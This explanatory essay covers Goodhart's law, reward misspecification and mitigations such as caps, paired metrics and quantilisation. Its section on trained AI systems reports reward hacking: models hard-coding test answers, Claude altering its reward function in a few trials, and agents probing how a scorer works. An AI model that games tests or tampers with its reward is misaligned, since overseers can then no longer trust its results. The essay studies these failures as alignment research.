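These standards protect the goal less well when people get ahead by scoring well on the metric. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 branch managers game the metric and outscore everyone else. If the firm promotes its 10 top scorers, all its new senior managers will have gamed the metric, even though nobody's standards have changed. An estimate of what staff will refuse to do should therefore account for whom the firm hires, promotes and dismisses.

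### The goal can run ahead of the metric

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, points out that a goal could also exceed its proxy instead of falling short of it, which he calls the reverse Goodhart problem. If a goal *V* falls short of a proxy *U*, then the goal 2*U* − *V* exceeds *U* by the same amount. In the invented example, *U* = *x* and *V* = *x* − *x*²/20, so 2*U* − *V* = *x* + *x*²/20.

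| Pressure | Proxy *U* | Goal *V* | Goal 2*U* − *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

At a pressure of 1, the two goals are almost equal. Once *V* starts to fall, the reversed goal rises more than twice as fast as the proxy. Aiming at a goal directly always does at least as well as aiming at a proxy, but that doesn't mean pushing the proxy will eventually lower the goal.

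His natural example is someone who wants to maximise total welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. Suppose one person has 1 unit of welfare and nine have 5. Raising the lowest from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the total. After that, raising the minimum by 1 requires raising all ten people by 1, which adds 10. But the example works only if helping the worst-off person takes little welfare from the others. If each unit that person gains takes 3 from the others, the minimum rises while the total falls.

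In Neth's example, the proxy is happiness (*x*) and the goal is happiness plus beauty (*x* + *y*). The reversed goal is then 2*x* − (*x* + *y*), or *x* − *y*, and someone with that goal would want beauty to disappear. So to expect harm, we also have to assume that the things a metric leaves out are mostly good and compete with the things it counts.

Reasoning from the extreme assumes that whatever a metric leaves out is valuable. This is often reasonable, because people tend to leave out things that are hard to measure, such as careful work, rather than things that are worthless. But the assumption can fail. If staff under pressure to close cases stop writing reports that nobody reads, the firm benefits in a way that resolution time doesn't measure.

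Armstrong also assumes in *When Goodharting is optimal* that each part of human values has diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Losing the last of something therefore does more harm than losing the same amount from an ample supply, which makes the extreme especially bad.

Whatever people value, a proxy may also stop correlating with the goal under very unfamiliar conditions, but that gives more reason to expect lost gains than lasting harm.

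### Sometimes maximising a proxy is the best policy

Armstrong also describes a robot that does best by committing entirely to one uncertain goal. The robot starts on the middle of three squares. One possible goal earns a point for each turn on the left square, and the other earns a point for each turn on the right. Suppose the robot has 100 turns and thinks the left goal is 51% likely to be correct.

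| Policy | Expected value if every turn counts equally | Expected value if returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| 100 turns on the left | 51 | 5.1 |
| 50 turns on the left, 1 crossing, 49 on the right | 49.5 | 7.0 |

In the middle column, a slight difference in probability makes the robot ignore one goal completely. Yet supporters of either goal could accept this policy before they knew which goal the robot would consider more likely. Each goal would have an even chance of getting all 100 turns, for an average of 50. A robot that kept moving between the sides would waste half its turns in the middle and give each goal only 25.

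The last column replaces the number of turns on each side with its square root, so later turns add less. The robot should now divide its time. It should also compromise if a square serves both goals well enough. If every turn on such a square earned 0.7 points for either goal, staying there would be worth 70 in the original version.

Armstrong concludes that we needn't be unduly afraid of maximising if four conditions hold:

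- The system weighs all the candidate goals by their probability instead of pursuing only the likeliest.
- The real goal is among the candidates, and the system doesn't mark it down for being complicated.
- The candidates use comparable scales, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger or easier to raise.
- Any diminishing returns are part of the calculation.

He thinks the second is the hardest to ensure. Ordinary business metrics also fail that one most clearly. A firm choosing between utilisation, margin and resolution time doesn't have its real goal among those options, so his result gives it little reason to maximise any of them.

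### Do trained AI systems maximise anything?

People who reason from extreme cases about AI often assume that a system will search for the highest possible score. One argument for this is that a capable system would avoid being led through a series of trades to a certain loss, and that to avoid this it must act as if it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

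According to a summary by Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects three claims behind this argument: that AI will avoid such exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what a maximiser would do. Bales challenges the second claim by imagining an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small. This breaks a standard rule of expected utility theory, but nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees such an agent a loss. Neth also challenges the third claim, arguing that a system that follows the rules is only guaranteed to maximise some utility function, which could be almost anything.

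Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) also challenges the assumption that a system trained with reward will seek reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button.

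Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system directly according to the rewards its actions earned. Critics object that this leaves out important methods, including the one behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that show when this is true.

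Critics now cite reward hacking in language models as evidence against Turner. He replies that a model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended solution, which doesn't show that it values reward for its own sake. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude towards altering its reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The experiment tested only tampering, and Turner accepts that different motives can produce the same behaviour. He also considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models encounter text about reward before this kind of training begins. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly interested in how the scorer worked, which is closer to reward-seeking than hard-coding answers is. But an agent might study a scorer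 only to find out what the task requires.

Turner's test would be more informative. In it, a system chooses between getting the reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting the reward. If the system reliably chose the reward without having been told to pursue it, that would be strong evidence against Turner's view.

Selecting for a high proxy score can do harm even if no system is trying to maximise anything. Best-of-*n* sampling eventually lowered the gold score without changing the language model. Training can also favour behaviour that exploits a proxy, whatever the system's goals.

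Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly. He compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about that. The argument from selection therefore supports predictions about behaviour during training, but is much weaker evidence of what a system will do when reward and task later diverge.

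*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction. A system that stops learning before its release keeps acting on the habits it has acquired, but reward no longer changes them. In a system that continues to learn, reward keeps changing the habits while the system acts on them. Extreme-case reasoning about the reward should therefore apply more strongly to the second kind, as it does to employees who learn every month which cases earn a bonus.

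### Raising the pressure in steps

To find the turning point, someone has to measure the goal itself as pressure on the metric increases. A help desk could tighten its target for resolution time a little, phone a random sample of customers to ask whether their problem is solved, and tighten the target again only if the share who say yes hasn't fallen. It would also need to keep one team on the old target throughout, so that the effects of a price rise or a faulty product aren't mistaken for effects of the tighter target.

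The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of customers say their problem is solved. If the firm phones 400 customers before a step and 400 after it, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a real fall of 3 points could easily look like chance. With 3,200 customers each time, the standard error is 1 point. Smaller steps do less damage when they go wrong, but detecting a change half as large takes four times as many calls.

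Stepwise testing also relies on performance on the true goal falling gradually. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. In one environment, the goal was to balance economic, health and political costs. Giving too little weight to health costs didn't lower the true reward, but ignoring political costs made it drop sharply as the agents became more capable. Other faulty proxies lowered it without a sharp drop. A good result at one step is therefore weak evidence about the next if the agents are also getting better at the task.

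Delay causes a similar problem, as when neglected machines take years to break down. The firm should wait long enough between steps for the slowest harm it is worried about to appear, or check for earlier signs such as worn parts.

Developers can sometimes calculate how far they can safely optimise a proxy instead of measuring the goal at every step. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule does this but gives up considerable reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, for a proxy correlated with the goal under existing behaviour, the gain in true reward is at least the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from that behaviour. Maximising this guaranteed gain prevents reward hacking. But in some cases the guaranteed gain never rises above zero even though a new policy would improve both the proxy and the goal, so a developer who relied on the guarantee would miss the improvement.

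### Caps and paired metrics

A cap removes the reward for pushing a metric further. A help desk could pay a bonus for reducing its mean resolution time to three hours and nothing extra for going lower. The cap needn't be exact if the goal changes slowly around its peak. In the invented example, a cap at any pressure between 8 and 12 gives at least 96% of the best possible result.

Another option is to restrict what the optimiser can change instead of limiting the score, but this helps only if the restriction keeps the optimiser away from the proxy's serious errors. In one version of the five-output example, the optimiser could adjust only one parameter, within a fixed range. With the first proxy, it reached a true reward of 0.60, compared with 0.40 under unrestricted optimisation. With the second proxy, a similar restriction still allowed the true reward to fall from 0.31 to 0.04.

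Paired metrics work when the easiest way to improve one makes the other worse. A help desk, for example, could pay its bonus for resolution time only if repeat contacts haven't risen. Utilisation can likewise be paired with waiting time, and profit margin with the condition of the machines. Neth warns that even a set of proxies can miss things nobody can measure. Help desk staff who close cases unsolved and make the phone number hard to find would do well on both measures.

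### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilisation*, a method that limits harm without locating the turning point (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). The system starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the best 10%.

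This limits harm because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. If the discrepancy can only make actions worse than the proxy indicates, then:

expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected harm of an ordinary action

Suppose a firm has 1,000 ordinary business plans, and one of them would cause a $1 million loss that the proxy doesn't count. In the worst case, that plan scores highest on the proxy.

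| Choose at random from | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Best 10% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Best 1% | 10% | $100,000 |
| Only the top plan | 100% | $1,000,000 |

The firm doesn't need to know which plan is harmful, only that ordinary plans do little harm on average. But picking at random can also give worse results. For the contractors with normally distributed noise, hiring the top scorer out of 1,000 gave an average goal value of 2.3, while picking at random from the top 10% would give about 1.2.

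Carey shows that the guarantee weakens if plans can turn out better than the proxy indicates, so the reverse Goodhart problem matters even to someone who worries only about harm. Suppose ordinary plans turn out $1,000 worse than the proxy indicates on average, but some turn out up to $500 better. Hidden benefits in the lower 90% could then offset larger hidden harms in the top 10% when the average is taken, and the bound on average harm for a random choice from the top 10% rises from $10,000 to $14,500. If hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee, and copying ordinary behaviour is safer.

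Carey also tried quantilisation in three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, the goal was for a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. Systems that maximised the proxy scored well on it but badly on the goal in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better on the goal. But quantilisation was substantially better than imitating the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when the system imitated the top 1%. In the other two tasks it did somewhat worse.

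Repeated choices can also undo the protection. With a *q* of 10%, a harm that requires three particular choices in a row can become 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Ranking and drawing whole plans instead of individual steps limits the increase to a factor of 10. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly where ordinary actions already tend to have extreme consequences, and that their results depend heavily on which actions count as ordinary.

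A firm can quantilise its choice of contractor by ranking the candidates and drawing one at random from the top of the list. How to train an AI system to do this is an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.
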